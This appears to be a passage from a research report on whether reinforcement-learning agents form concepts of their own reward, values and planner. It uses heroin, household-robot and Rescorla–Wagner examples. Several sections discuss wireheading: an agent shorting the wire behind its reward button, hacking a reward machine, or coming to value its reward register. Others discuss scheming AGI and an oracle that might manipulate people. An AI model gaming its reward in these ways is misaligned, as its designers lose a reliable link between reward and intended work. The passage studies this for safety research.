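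V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

The sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. C(u | s, r) is what the agent will believe about u after receiving reward r in state s.

Everitt and Hutter prove that this value always equals the reward the agent expects, so the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would. The heroin example again shows why. Suppose there are two possible utility functions, one that assigns the drugged state a value of 1 and one that assigns it 0, and the agent is 10% confident in the first. The agent is certain that the drug will produce a reward of 1, so it can foresee that after taking the drug it will be certain of the first utility function. Therefore V(a) = 1, and it takes the drug.

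An extra rule lets the agent take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, B and C assign the same probability to each possible reward. Here B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 0.1, so the rule forbids the drug. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), so the agent judges each outcome by its present beliefs about what is valuable.

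This weakens the claim in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that people avoid pursuing reward for its own sake because they have beliefs about their values. An agent can have such beliefs and still take the drug. Explaining away could replace the extra rule, but only if the agent's model allows reward to have some cause other than value, which the formula for C does not. Everitt and Hutter chose their rule because it can work even when nobody can tell from an agent's internal state whether it thinks its rewards are false.

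Everitt and Hutter's agent also avoids Byrnes's problem about marking a variable, because the designers specify the possible utility functions in advance and write u into the formula for choosing actions. This is a simple example of the built-in structure Wentworth has in mind. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify those utility functions reliably.

### Taking heroin while judging it bad

Now suppose the woman has become addicted. She takes heroin while sincerely thinking that she shouldn't. In 2024 Wentworth held that people choose whatever has the highest expected value, averaging over their uncertainty about their own values. That view doesn't easily explain how she could take the drug while estimating its value as low.

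Wentworth changed his mind on this in response to Byrnes's question about what drives decisions. People sometimes do things that they know at the time are plainly against their values. He reasoned that if estimated values drove their choices, the conflict wouldn't be obvious to them in the moment. He tentatively concluded that neither true values nor estimated values directly drive moment-to-moment decisions.

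Byrnes treats addiction as an ordinary case of a plan that appeals under one description and repels under another. In a made-up example where scores add, a woman's thought of the rush at first scores 8 and her thought of herself taking heroin scores −12. The total is −4, so she declines. After months of use, the rush scores 15, the total is 3, and she takes it. The thought of herself taking heroin still scores −12, and she may well report that disapproval if asked about her values.

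For this reason Byrnes thinks that Wentworth's "values" are closer to what most people call desires. Byrnes desires to scratch an itchy nose but wouldn't call that one of his values. Wentworth disagreed, because he values satisfying his desires, and an AI that shared his values would make sure the nose got scratched. Byrnes replied that he would be just as happy if the AI removed the itch, but would object if it removed his wish to have children. He uses "value" to mean something that motivates a person both in itself and when they think of themselves doing it. On this definition, an agent with no concept of itself could have desires but no values.

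Another commenter doubted that people can act against their values at all. Byrnes had bet that someone who stays in bed after the alarm, knowing they will probably miss their train, would say they were not acting in accordance with their values. The commenter agreed but didn't think this answer showed that the person was acting against their values, because people want to give respectable answers and many are bad at introspection. Perhaps the person values both comfort and punctuality, comfort outweighed punctuality, and they don't endorse the result. If so, Wentworth conceded too much, because estimated values could still be driving the choice while the person misreports them. This is harder to believe of an addict who has spent money and effort trying to stop, because the evidence that they value stopping isn't limited to what they say.

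If the concession stands, the two models are compatible. Something other than an estimate of values drives decisions, and Byrnes's value function could be that thing. The estimate would then be one of the concepts the value function scores. The remaining dispute would be whether the estimate is built in or learned.

### Goals as models

Predictive processing is a family of theories about the brain in which both beliefs and goals are generative models, which produce predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Active inference, a closely related approach, treats choosing an action as an inference problem too. In *On Goal-Models*, AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on these ideas to propose that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea still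 inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

Ngo contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which assign a number to every possible state of the world but usually depend on fairly simple features. An architect's idea of a great cathedral covers how all the parts fit together, but the architect might be unable to score a very different cathedral or choose between gambles on two such cathedrals. The architect can still tell which changes would bring the building closer to the ideal. Similarly, a rocket corrects its course towards the target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

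People also have to choose which goals to pursue, and Ngo suggests that they do this by protecting a self-image, such as "I'm a good person". They pick goals and plans that fit it and avoid evidence against it. On this account, the woman declines heroin because taking it would conflict with her self-image, and an addict would often avoid thinking about her addiction. The addict who judges the drug bad as she takes it is harder to explain. Ngo suggests that a world model may consist of many smaller models that sometimes disagree, which might explain her behavior, but he says that the real question is how such models reach agreement.

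A comment on the post describes a working system of roughly this type, the decision transformer, which is a network trained to predict recorded behaviour, such as Atari games. To make it play, a user specifies that the player goes on to win, and the network outputs the moves it predicts such a player would make. It plays decently without a reward or utility function. But it doesn't model cause and effect, and it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win.

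Byrnes's objection also applies here. If beliefs and goals are both models that make predictions, something must determine which ones the agent revises when they turn out wrong and which ones it acts to make true. In the decision transformer, the user does this by specifying a win. In people, Ngo traces it to reward. When a commenter asked where identities come from, he said new ones have to fit with older ones, and the oldest ultimately rest on what the brain's chemistry rewarded. Once established, an identity can withstand a lot of negative reward, as when people keep theirs under torture.

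Wentworth and Lorell reject the stronger claim, which they attribute to supporters of active inference, that every adaptive system must contain a map of its surroundings. They argue that the mathematics doesn't support it and that a system can adapt without representing anything. Such a system would have no model of its own values either.

### Training the two to agree

Beliefs and values often change together, as they do when someone learns that escamoles are healthy. This doesn't require them to be in one model, because two separate components can also learn to agree. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, trained a world model and a value function to satisfy the Bellman equation jointly. Both change during imagined practice, whereas in an older method called Dyna only the value function changes to fit the world model.

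Suppose the household robot imagines picking up a plate and then putting it in the rack. The value function gives 5 to the first imagined situation and 8 to the second, with no reward in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first should score 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is 2.2 more than it does. Dyna would raise the score of the first situation. The version that worked best for Farquhar and colleagues does this and also adjusts the world model, so that the robot predicts a first situation that the value function scores more highly.

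Farquhar and colleagues tested this version on Sokoban and five Atari games, and it learned from less experience than the baseline agent in all but one of the six. It modestly improved the median score across 57 Atari games and beat the baseline at Go on a small board. A different version, which adjusted every term in the equation at once, did badly. The researchers suspected that it had become consistent in a trivial way, such as by predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere. All the versions therefore also needed training on real experience. In a simpler test, when the reward model began with large errors, enforcing agreement could spread those errors into the world model and from there back into the value function.

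The value function and the world model in these agents influence each other throughout training but remain separate functions. The method does not require the world model to represent the value function, so the two can agree closely even if the agent has no concept of its own values.

### What an agent starts with

On Byrnes's view, an agent like this can make plans, score them and learn from the results without ever forming a concept of its values. If it does form one, it learns that concept the same way it learns its others, and the concept may be wrong.

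In Wentworth's view, the agent has a variable for its values from the start, because the structure is built in and experience only supplies the estimates. But the agent may not recognise these values as its own. Wentworth describes the brain as projecting value onto things in the world, so a child who loves sports cars may see the wonderfulness as a property of the cars. If we classify concepts by what the child takes them to be about, the child's concept of this value is about cars and therefore exogenous. The child would still have to learn that the wonderfulness depends on the child rather than the car.

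## When a learner can form a concept of its own reward, values or planner

A child can learn that the wonderfulness of a sports car depends on the child only if something in the child's experience reveals it. More generally, an agent will form a concept of its own reward signal, value function or planner, and treat it as its own, if four conditions hold:

- The machinery leaves a trace in the data from which the world model learns.
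- Modelling that trace improves the world model's predictions.
- The learning algorithm finds the pattern.
- The agent identifies the thing it has modelled as part of itself.

An agent that meets every condition except the last is like the robot with the service manual, which mistook its own value function for another machine's.

### A trace in the data

Byrnes thinks ordinary predictive learning is enough for a learner to start modeling itself. A baby who often sees cars forms a concept of a car, and her world model then learns to predict when that concept will become active, such as when she looks at a street. Such predictions would all concern outside things if people only watched the world, but people also act and direct their attention. An adult's concept of a car may therefore become active because the adult feels like going for a drive or is anxious about driving, and predicting that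 requires a model of what is going on in the adult's own mind. Byrnes concludes that any system that can act and has a general algorithm for predictive learning has an incentive to model itself.

Byrnes uses "exogenous" and "endogenous" in this argument to describe why a concept becomes active. In this report's sense, though, the concept of a car is exogenous even when worry brings it to mind.

One reader asked what these predictions are good for, since seeing a road helps to predict the sight of a car, but feeling anxious about cars doesn't make one appear. Another replied that the brain may predict its own activity by default, because a cluster of neurons can't tell whether the activity reaching it began inside or outside the brain. If so, traces of the agent's desires and plans will appear everywhere in what a world model predicts if it is trained to predict its own internal activity,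 but only in the effects of the agent's actions if it is trained to predict only camera images.

Many world models in reinforcement learning gain little from representing even those effects. They take the chosen action as an input and predict what follows, such as what the camera will show if the robot puts the plate in the rack. Because the model already has the action, the reasons for choosing it add nothing to the prediction. A model of the planner helps only when the world model has to predict beyond the actions it receives, such as where the robot will be in an hour.

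### What the concept saves and what it costs

Suppose X is what the world model has to predict next, K is the information it already uses, and M is the state of some part of the machinery, such as the value function's current scores. The amount that M could add to the prediction is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(X; M | K) = H(X | K) − H(X | K, M)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(X | K) is the uncertainty about X when the model uses K alone, and H(X | K, M) is the uncertainty when it also uses M. If the two are equal, a concept of M cannot improve its prediction of X.

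Suppose the household robot has dirty plates and a basket of laundry waiting. From the camera image alone, its world model can only give even odds on which job the robot will start, an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the model also had the value function's scores, it could predict the job with 90% confidence, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The scores therefore reduce uncertainty by 0.53 bits per choice, or about 0.01 bits per time step if the robot faces such a choice once every 50 steps.

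K has to be the information the model uses, not everything it has received. The robot's starting parameters, history and learning rule determine its scores. A reasoner with unlimited computing power that knew all three could work out the scores, so it would gain nothing from a separate concept of them. An actual world model can't do this, so a compact concept of the scores is useful to it.

The concept also has a cost, because it makes the world model more complicated. One way to compare the two is *description length*, which is the sum of two quantities:

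L(model) + L(data | model)

L(model) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model. L(data | model) is the number of bits it takes to record the data using the model, and it falls as the predictions improve. If a concept of the value function adds 200 bits to the model and saves 0.01 bits a step, the savings equal the added bits after 200 / 0.01 = 20,000 steps, or 400 choices between jobs. These numbers are only an illustration, and there is no agreed way to measure the length of a single concept in a neural network.

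The same arithmetic applies to an ideal learner that spreads weight over many hypotheses and shifts it towards those that predict well. *Embedded Agency* describes a guarantee that such a learner's total loss never exceeds that of any one hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, which is 200 bits for a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. A hypothesis that includes the concept might therefore start with 2²⁰⁰ times less weight than one that leaves it out, and still catch up after 20,000 steps.

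This assumes that the concept stays accurate long enough to be worth learning. If the robot's value function changes every 5,000 steps, a concept of which jobs it currently prefers will be out of date too soon. A concept of something steadier might last, such as the robot's tendency to repeat whatever recently went well. An agent that is still learning quickly may therefore find it easier to form a concept of how it learns than of what it currently wants.

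### Finding the pattern and recognising it

A useful concept may still never form. Byrnes told a reader that a learning algorithm can have an incentive to capture a pattern in its data but fail to. The network may be too small, or the data may run out. In the example above, a robot that stopped learning after 10,000 steps would have recovered only half the cost.

A concept may also form without an obvious incentive. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) says a learning algorithm is "incentivized" to do whatever training optimizes it to do, plus anything that helps with this or tends to come with it. The post warns that it is risky to rule something out just because it isn't incentivized, since it may help in a way people have overlooked or be simple enough to arise by chance.

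The agent must then recognise the machinery as its own. Researchers test something similar in animals by checking whether an animal uses a mirror to find a mark on its body that it could not otherwise detect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as a widely accepted measure of self-awareness in animals and infants. But a concept of one's own body is exogenous, so an animal could pass the test without any concept of its desires. A closer test for the household robot would be to change its value function, show it a record of the change, and see whether it revises its predictions of its own behaviour.

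Recognition also adds to the description length. If the robot knows that it is one of 1,024 equally likely machines, it needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to specify which one it is. This is a small addition if the robot already has a detailed concept of how all these machines work.

### Three routes to the concept

Designers can feed the reward signal directly into the world model. The model then has to predict reward along with its other inputs, so it is likely to form a concept of reward early. The agent hardly needs to work out whose reward it is, since the signal is always its own. One of Byrnes's readers presumed that human brains have such a connection, because people are clearly aware of something like reward. A reward input doesn't reveal the value function or the planner, but designers could feed those into the world model too.

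The agent can also infer its machinery from its own behaviour, as the robot does when it notices that it usually loads the dishwasher before it folds the laundry. This is slower, and the result is less certain because several value functions could lead to the same behaviour. But the agent can still form concepts of habits, desires and planning this way, without any special wiring. It may also start with concepts it formed by watching others, as Byrnes supposes toddlers do.

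A third route is text about learning machines. An agent that reads textbooks on reinforcement learning needs a concept of a value function just to predict the text, so it has already done most of the learning the concept requires. It may still not apply the concept to itself. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Byrnes imagines a predictive system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The system might learn from news stories that an AI project is using that computer and still not conclude that the project is "me". Language models learn a great deal from text about learning machines, and experimenters have begun to measure the models' self-knowledge.

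### Fish, children and adults

Byrnes supposes that fish and very young children have no model of their value function. This may seem to conflict with his argument about prediction, because fish act and presumably learn to predict. He has also said that many invertebrates presumably have an incentive to build self-models. Both claims can be true if fish have the incentive but their learning fails to find the pattern, or if fish rarely gain much from predicting their own behaviour. Neither claim comes with direct evidence about what fish represent.

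As deAlwis notes in *SSPP 2025*, children attribute different desires to different people well before they pass standard tests of understanding that a person can have a false belief. So they form a concept of wanting early, at least for other people.

Understanding how desires interact seems to take longer. Choe, Keil and Bloom asked adults and children aged four to seven to explain cases in which conflicting mental states lead a person to act against their own desires. The researchers call this a Ulysses conflict. Only the adults could explain it adequately. A child might therefore be able to think "I want a biscuit" for years before having a concept of desires that conflict in one mind.

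Young children also have trouble predicting a future desire that conflicts with how they feel now. A thirsty child who wants water finds it hard to imagine wanting pretzels tomorrow. Martin-Ordas and Atance found in *What will you want tomorrow?* that children, unlike adults, also make mistakes about another person's future desires. So the difficulty may come from how children think about desires in general rather than from a specific lack of self-knowledge.

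Researchers have proposed that adults have several self-models. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) lists the body schema, which is the brain's model of the body, and possible models of the brain's own attention and of its decision-making. By the definition used here, the concepts in the body schema are exogenous, and those in the other two models would be endogenous.

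### AIXI, MuZero and SubjectZero

The theoretical agent AIXI takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. It assigns weights to all computable environments, each of which takes its actions as input. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a world with a slot for the agent. AIXI receives its reward directly and has to predict it, so it can model whatever in the environment produces it. But none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. It might model a computer in the environment that runs an approximation of AIXI, but nothing in the theory would identify that computer as AIXI.

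The program MuZero learned to play Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. From a compressed internal state, the model predicts the next internal state, the reward, the value and a promising action. It can output "value 8" without having any concept of value, because the part that outputs the 8 is the value function itself. A concept of the value function would be a further variable that helped to predict something else, such as the program's move three turns later.

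MuZero's prediction of promising actions comes closer to a self-model. MuZero learns this prediction by imitating the results of its own search, so in a sense it predicts its own planner. But the search uses the prediction to guide which moves it examines, not as information about the search itself. MuZero's internal state might still contain a concept of value, and finding out would require probes and interventions like those of Bush and colleagues.

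In *Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction*, Nachkov (2024) added an explicit self-model to MuZero and called the result SubjectZero. It plays Pong, controlling one of two paddles that hit a ball back and forth. SubjectZero stores a learned vector for each paddle and one for the ball. One network learns to locate all three objects, using correct positions from the game's memory. Another learns to predict a signal meant to represent the state of the agent's body. The signal is −1 if the ball has passed the agent's paddle, 1 if it has passed the opponent's, and 0 otherwise. SubjectZero adds this second network's features to the vector for its own paddle, then uses the combined information to plan.

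Nachkov deliberately made the body signal very similar to the game's reward, so SubjectZero has something close to a concept of its reward signal. But the paddle vector mostly represents a body, and nothing in the design represents the value function or planner. SubjectZero also didn't have to discover which paddle it controls, because Nachkov attached the body signal to the right one. The agent learned to play Pong well, but Nachkov didn't compare it with the same agent without the self-model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the self-model helped.

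Nachkov considered adding a network to predict SubjectZero's own attention, which would have been a more clearly endogenous self-model. He left it out because the predicted attention would contain no information about the task. In a game as simple as Pong, a concept of the agent's own workings may not help enough to justify the extra network.

### Why an agent cannot contain a full copy of itself

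An agent that is part of the world it models cannot model everything in full detail, because it would have to model itself in full detail too. *Embedded Agency* points out that this self-model would be as big as the whole agent. Suppose the household robot has 8 gigabytes of memory. An exact record of that memory could fill all 8 gigabytes and leave no room for a model of the kitchen. The record would also be part of the memory, so it would have to include a record of itself.

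Running such a copy would be no easier than storing it. A faithful simulation of a robot that is simulating itself would have to start its own simulation, which would have to start another, and so on without end. The robot could store its planner's source code, which may be quite short, and still not know what the planner will choose. The quickest way to find out might be to let the planner run.

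A limit on size prevents an agent from having a perfect model of itself, but the agent can still have a useful abstract one that leaves out nearly everything. People think about rooms in terms of tables and chairs, without tracking atoms, and an agent can think about itself in the same way. "I do the dishes before the laundry nine times in ten" ignores almost all of the robot's parameters, but it still predicts what the robot will do. The concept in the 200-bit example is also an abstract self-model.

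Abstraction doesn't remove every obstacle. *Embedded Agency* imagines someone who has to map the final route of a road while the builders, who can see the map, deliberately choose a different route. Similarly, if the robot's planner read every forecast of its next job and then picked a different job, no definite forecast could be right, however much memory the robot had. Probabilistic forecasts sometimes help. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with probability 1/3 can announce these probabilities without giving the opponent an advantage.

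Even a correct forecast of its own choice can keep an agent from evaluating the alternatives if the agent is certain of it. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows that it will take the $10. It would normally calculate the expected result of taking the $5 by dividing by the probability that it does so, but that probability is zero, so the result is undefined. *Embedded Agency* describes a related agent that chooses by searching for proofs. It can take the $5 because it proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, which is true in formal logic only because it doesn't take the $10. A planner may therefore work better with a self-model that leaves the present choice open.

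### Whether competence forces a self-model

If capable agents had to model themselves, nobody could build a capable agent without endogenous concepts. The closest result is a theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), but it concerns models of the environment.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

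Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n = 101 and about 0.0075 when n = 10,001, so agents that succeed at longer goals must encode more accurate models.

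In the proof, an observer gives the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, a robot might have a worn switch that starts the dishwasher with some unknown probability each time it is pressed. The observer asks the robot to start the dishwasher either at most k times in 100 presses or more than k times, and sees which goal it pursues. The value of k at which a competent robot changes its choice gives an estimate of the switch's reliability. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

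The recovered model gives the result of each action but not which action the agent will choose. An observer who extracted it from the household robot would learn how often the switch works, but not whether the robot has a concept of its value function or planner. Richens and colleagues also say that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent plans with that model, or what the agent knows about its environment in a deeper sense.

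One might try to extend the theorem by counting the robot's reward register, value function and planner as part of the environment. If the register were part of the visible state, and the robot could reliably achieve goals such as "make the register read 10", its policy would have to encode how its actions affect the register. Including the value function and planner would be much harder. A robot usually can't see all of its own parameters, and it might never get back to its earlier state if it erased its planner. Both problems break the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also treats the agent as a fixed rule for choosing actions, so it doesn't cover an agent that rewrites that rule.

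Some agents don't even need a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next state even if the environment's transition probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. Agents can also plan far ahead without modelling themselves. Antikythera's *Other Minds* describes AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, as looking as many moves ahead as possible but considering the board afresh on every turn. It keeps no explicit memory of its earlier plans and has no sense of a self acting in the world, yet it beat the best human players.

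A self-model is more useful when an agent can't work out all its future choices in advance. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city but leaves the smaller decisions for later, and so has to trust their future self to make them well. A household robot that knew it planned slowly in crowded rooms could start clearing the table before the guests arrived.

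*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* offers another reason, arguing that intelligent agents in general may develop metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, because they have to model other agents who are modelling them. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who opens with rock too often needs to know this before an opponent exploits it. These are good reasons to expect self-models in agents that make long plans or deal with people, but they do not show that every competent agent must have one. A rough concept of one's own habits would often be enough.

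### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

In 2019, Byrnes proposed preventing self-models altogether, though he called the proposal preliminary brainstorming. In his design, an AI learns to predict hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as the internet, but its world model contains no concept of "me". To ask it about cancer, a user would request the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. Byrnes thought such a system would have no reason to manipulate people or protect itself, since it wouldn't know that it existed. He suggested that programmers might label some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then verify that the two never mix.

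Byrnes soon withdrew his claim that any program that takes an input and computes a fixed answer would be unaware of itself. He also retracted his claim about an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, because such a predictor works by selecting another algorithm, which might model itself. A commenter argued that knowing it affects the world often helps a predictor, so the more realistic designs could easily form self-models as well. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safer, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be one.

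The description-length argument supports this objection. Suppose a newspaper prints one of the oracle's answers, and the answer takes 500 bits to record. If the oracle could recognise the answer as the result of its own calculation, it could save most of those bits. A single news story might then save more bits than a 200-bit self-model adds.

Byrnes saw that the oracle would read about itself if people kept using it. He expected it to model the famous oracle in Mexico the same way it modelled anything else in the news, and perhaps to read its own source code. To be safe, he suggested asking only for cures discovered by people with no access to AI oracles. Once the oracle had read about itself, its model of its own machinery would be an endogenous concept, and the design would only prevent it from recognising that machinery as its own.

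Other commenters doubted that this would be enough for safety. One pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself, yet it has become more efficient and filled the world with things that evolve. Another argued that the danger comes from systems that choose their outputs for their consequences, whether or not they can identify the computer they run on. This commenter also expected people to soon use any such powerful world model to build an agent. Byrnes expected that an agent built to be self-unaware would immediately start modelling itself, so his design doesn't help with the household robot.

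### Withholding the reward signal

A narrower proposal is to keep the reward signal out of the world model's inputs. One of Byrnes's readers suggested this as a "hacky patch" against wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If the world model has no variable for reward, the agent can't want reward as reward. The household robot's checking program would still write 10 into the register, and the value function would still learn from it, but the world model would never receive the number.

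The same reader called the fix unstable and would not rely on it, because it works only if the agent never looks at its own variables while running. The agent could also form a concept of reward without reading the register. If the robot noticed that it became keener on any job after a small light came on beside the dishwasher, it might infer that something was reinforcing its behaviour. If it had read about reinforcement learning, it would already have a name for the cause. Withholding the signal therefore seems more likely to delay a concept of reward than to prevent one, and it does nothing to prevent concepts of the value function or planner.

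It also conflicts with designs that predict reward in order to plan. MuZero's internal state must contain the information needed to predict reward, because training corrects the state whenever the prediction is wrong. Removing reward from the inputs would not stop this training. Designers could train a separate reward model without letting its errors change the world model, but the world model might then miss details that affect reward, such as whether the dishwasher door has clicked shut.

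## How a concept of reward or of the self acquires value

Suppose the household robot has formed a concept of its reward register and accurately predicts that the number will jump to 10 whenever it finishes a job. This alone gives it no reason to want the number to go up, because its value function may still assign a score of zero to the thought of the register reading 10.

Byrnes describes a brain-like agent as running two learning algorithms at once, one for its world model and one for its desires. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes their world model but not what they want. If they try a new activity and find it very pleasant, they gain a desire to do it again. Learning a fact about reward, like learning the capital of Uganda, changes the agent's world model and not its desires. It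 can change what the agent does, but only by showing it new ways to get things it already values.

Knowing that a drug would be rewarding doesn't create a desire for it, as in the case of the woman who had never taken heroin. People get addicted by using drugs. *Reward button alignment* applies this to an AGI whose reward comes from a button on the wall. To make the AGI want the button pressed, the programmers have to press it a few times while the AGI watches, because telling the AGI about it isn't enough. Byrnes expects a few presses to be enough, just as one delicious meal is enough to make someone book a second visit to a restaurant and plan how to get there.

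### The active thought gets the credit

Byrnes proposes, as a first approximation, that credit goes to whatever thought is active when a reward prediction error occurs. This follows from how a value function learns. It scores the concepts active at that moment, and if the score turns out too low, the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters that contributed to it. Inactive concepts contributed nothing, so their values stay the same.

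The rule applies to the active concept whether or not that concept had anything to do with the reward. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize might credit their own skill or their lucky underwear. Byrnes retells the story of a woman who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, then realized later that evening she was coming down with flu. An unexpected 10 points might likewise raise the value of a loaded dishwasher, the hum of its motor or the reward register, depending on which concept is active in the robot's world model.

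Credit assignment can also turn a means into something the agent wants for its own sake. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out only to check Twitter. After a while he reached for it without knowing why. A reward concept might gain value in the same way. If the robot looks at its register after each job to confirm that the job is done, it could come to like looking at the register.

An agent can't directly control how its concepts acquire value, but it may have some indirect control because it can influence what it thinks about. Byrnes can't cry at will, but he can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He suspects that, with planning and some skill at self-reflection, someone could learn to like something they hate by having the right thoughts at the right time.

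### Timing and simple predictors

"Active when the error occurs" doesn't specify the exact moment. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly turns attention to the pain first and assigns credit afterwards. If it instead assigned credit to whatever the person was thinking just before the pain, someone punched in the back by a stranger while thinking about last night's television would wince whenever they remembered the programme. The delay is much longer for nausea, which creates an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier. This apparently happens because the neurons that represent a taste stay in a special state, called an eligibility trace, for several hours after they fire.

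For reward, Byrnes guesses that most of the credit goes to concepts that became active slightly before the error, perhaps by half a second. The reward register is therefore less likely to gain value than the click of the dishwasher door, because the register changes only as the reward arrives, while the click comes just before it. In *Reward button alignment*, the sight of someone pressing the button easily gets credit because it is conspicuous and reward reliably follows at once. The AGI therefore comes to want people to press the button. It doesn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring perfectly.

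One reader objected that this works only for a narrow range of intelligence. A very dim agent would enjoy videos of the button, a smarter one would care about the real button, and one slightly smarter than that would turn to the wire. Byrnes replied that no reward follows the video, so an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in it, and that understanding the wire does not make the agent value it. But his answer depends on the agent never shorting the wire, because the reward that followed would make it want to do so again.

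Timing also does less to stop a concept of expected reward from acquiring value. When the door clicks, the robot may think "10 points are coming" just before the reward arrives. This concept is as endogenous as the concept of the register, and it is active at the right time to receive credit.

Byrnes also suggests that credit assignment may have a built-in bias, or prior, towards certain kinds of concept. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting. They don't easily learn to freeze at a taste that comes before a shock, or to feel sick at a sound that comes before vomiting, possibly because the part of the brain that predicts nausea receives information about tastes but not about sounds. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests that a similar bias may favour simple functions of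 sensory input over abstract ideas, although he says he is still confused about how it works.

Such a bias would favour the click of the door over an abstract idea like "the signal that trains me", but it could also favour reward if the designers run a wire from the register to one of the robot's sensors. The reward signal would then be a simple sensory input, possibly the simplest predictor the robot has.

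### Finders keepers

Byrnes calls his third consideration "finders keepers". A child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. By then the concept of eating candy already predicts it well, so no reward prediction error remains to give value to the concept of the signals.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An experimenter first teaches a rat that a tone predicts a shock, then presents the tone and a light together before the same shock. When the light later appears alone, the rat usually shows little fear of it. The tone already predicted the shock, so the rat learned little about the light.

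The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of this kind of learning, shows how blocking works. After each trial, every active concept changes in value by the same amount:

Δw = α(r − Σw)

Here w is the value of a concept, r is the reward, Σw is the sum of the values of all active concepts, and α is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the reward prediction error. This is a special case of the temporal-difference rule in which the discount factor is zero and the value function adds up the values of the active concepts.

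Suppose the robot also gets a reward of r = 1 for returning to its charging dock, and let α = 0.5. All values start at zero. If the dock is the only active concept, its value rises to 0.5 after the first trial, then to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375.

Before the fifth trial, the robot forms a concept of its reward register, and from then on it thinks of both the dock and the register whenever it docks. The error is 1 − 0.9375 = 0.0625, so each concept gains half, 0.03125. The dock is then worth 0.96875 and the register 0.03125. Together they predict the reward exactly, so learning stops.

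If the robot thinks of both concepts from the first trial, the error is 1 and each concept gains 0.5. Their values again add up to the full reward, so learning stops. The reward and the learning rule are the same as before, but the register ends up worth 16 times as much because the robot formed the concept of it earlier.

These figures are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They assume that the rule is linear, that the concepts are equally salient (equally good at attracting credit) and that all values start at zero. They also treat each trial as a single moment, which removes the effect of timing.

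### A concept that every job shares

The docking example has only one rewarded activity. The robot's four household jobs have different results, but the same register fills after each of them. *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs* describes a machine that gives out a cookie whenever some random thing happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. Someone who used it would want the cookies but wouldn't come to love wispy clouds, and if they could safely hack the machine to get cookies, they would never think about clouds again. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue expects an AGI to treat its reward button the same way.

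The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce this result too. Suppose the robot has the register in mind during every job from the start, and each job earns r = 1. The first evening goes like this:

| Job | Error | Value of the job afterwards | Value of the register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the dishwasher | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sweeping the floor | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Folding the laundry | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
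| Watering the plants | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |

The next evening, the dishwasher and the register together predict 1.4375, which is more than the reward, so both lose value. After many evenings, the register tends to 0.8 and each job to 0.2. The register gains more because it takes part in every update, while each job takes part in only a quarter of them. With nine jobs, the register would tend to 0.9 and each job to 0.1.

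The order of learning still matters. If the robot practises each of the four jobs alone for four trials before it starts thinking about the register, the register's value tends to 0.05. If it then learns a fifth job with the register in mind from the first trial, and keeps practising the others in the same way, the value tends to about 0.21. After ten new jobs, it tends to about 0.68. Blocking limits only the value a late concept gains from rewards the robot could already predict, so the concept can still gain value from each new source of reward.

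These results also require the robot to think about the register every time it does a job. The register physically changes after every rewarded job, but the rule credits only active concepts, and the robot may be thinking about the plates instead. Suppose the robot sometimes does even one of the four jobs without thinking about the register and still gets the reward. Then only values of 1 for each job and 0 for the register predict every reward correctly, and the rule approaches these values with enough practice. An agent that can work without thinking about reward could therefore lose any desire for reward it had.

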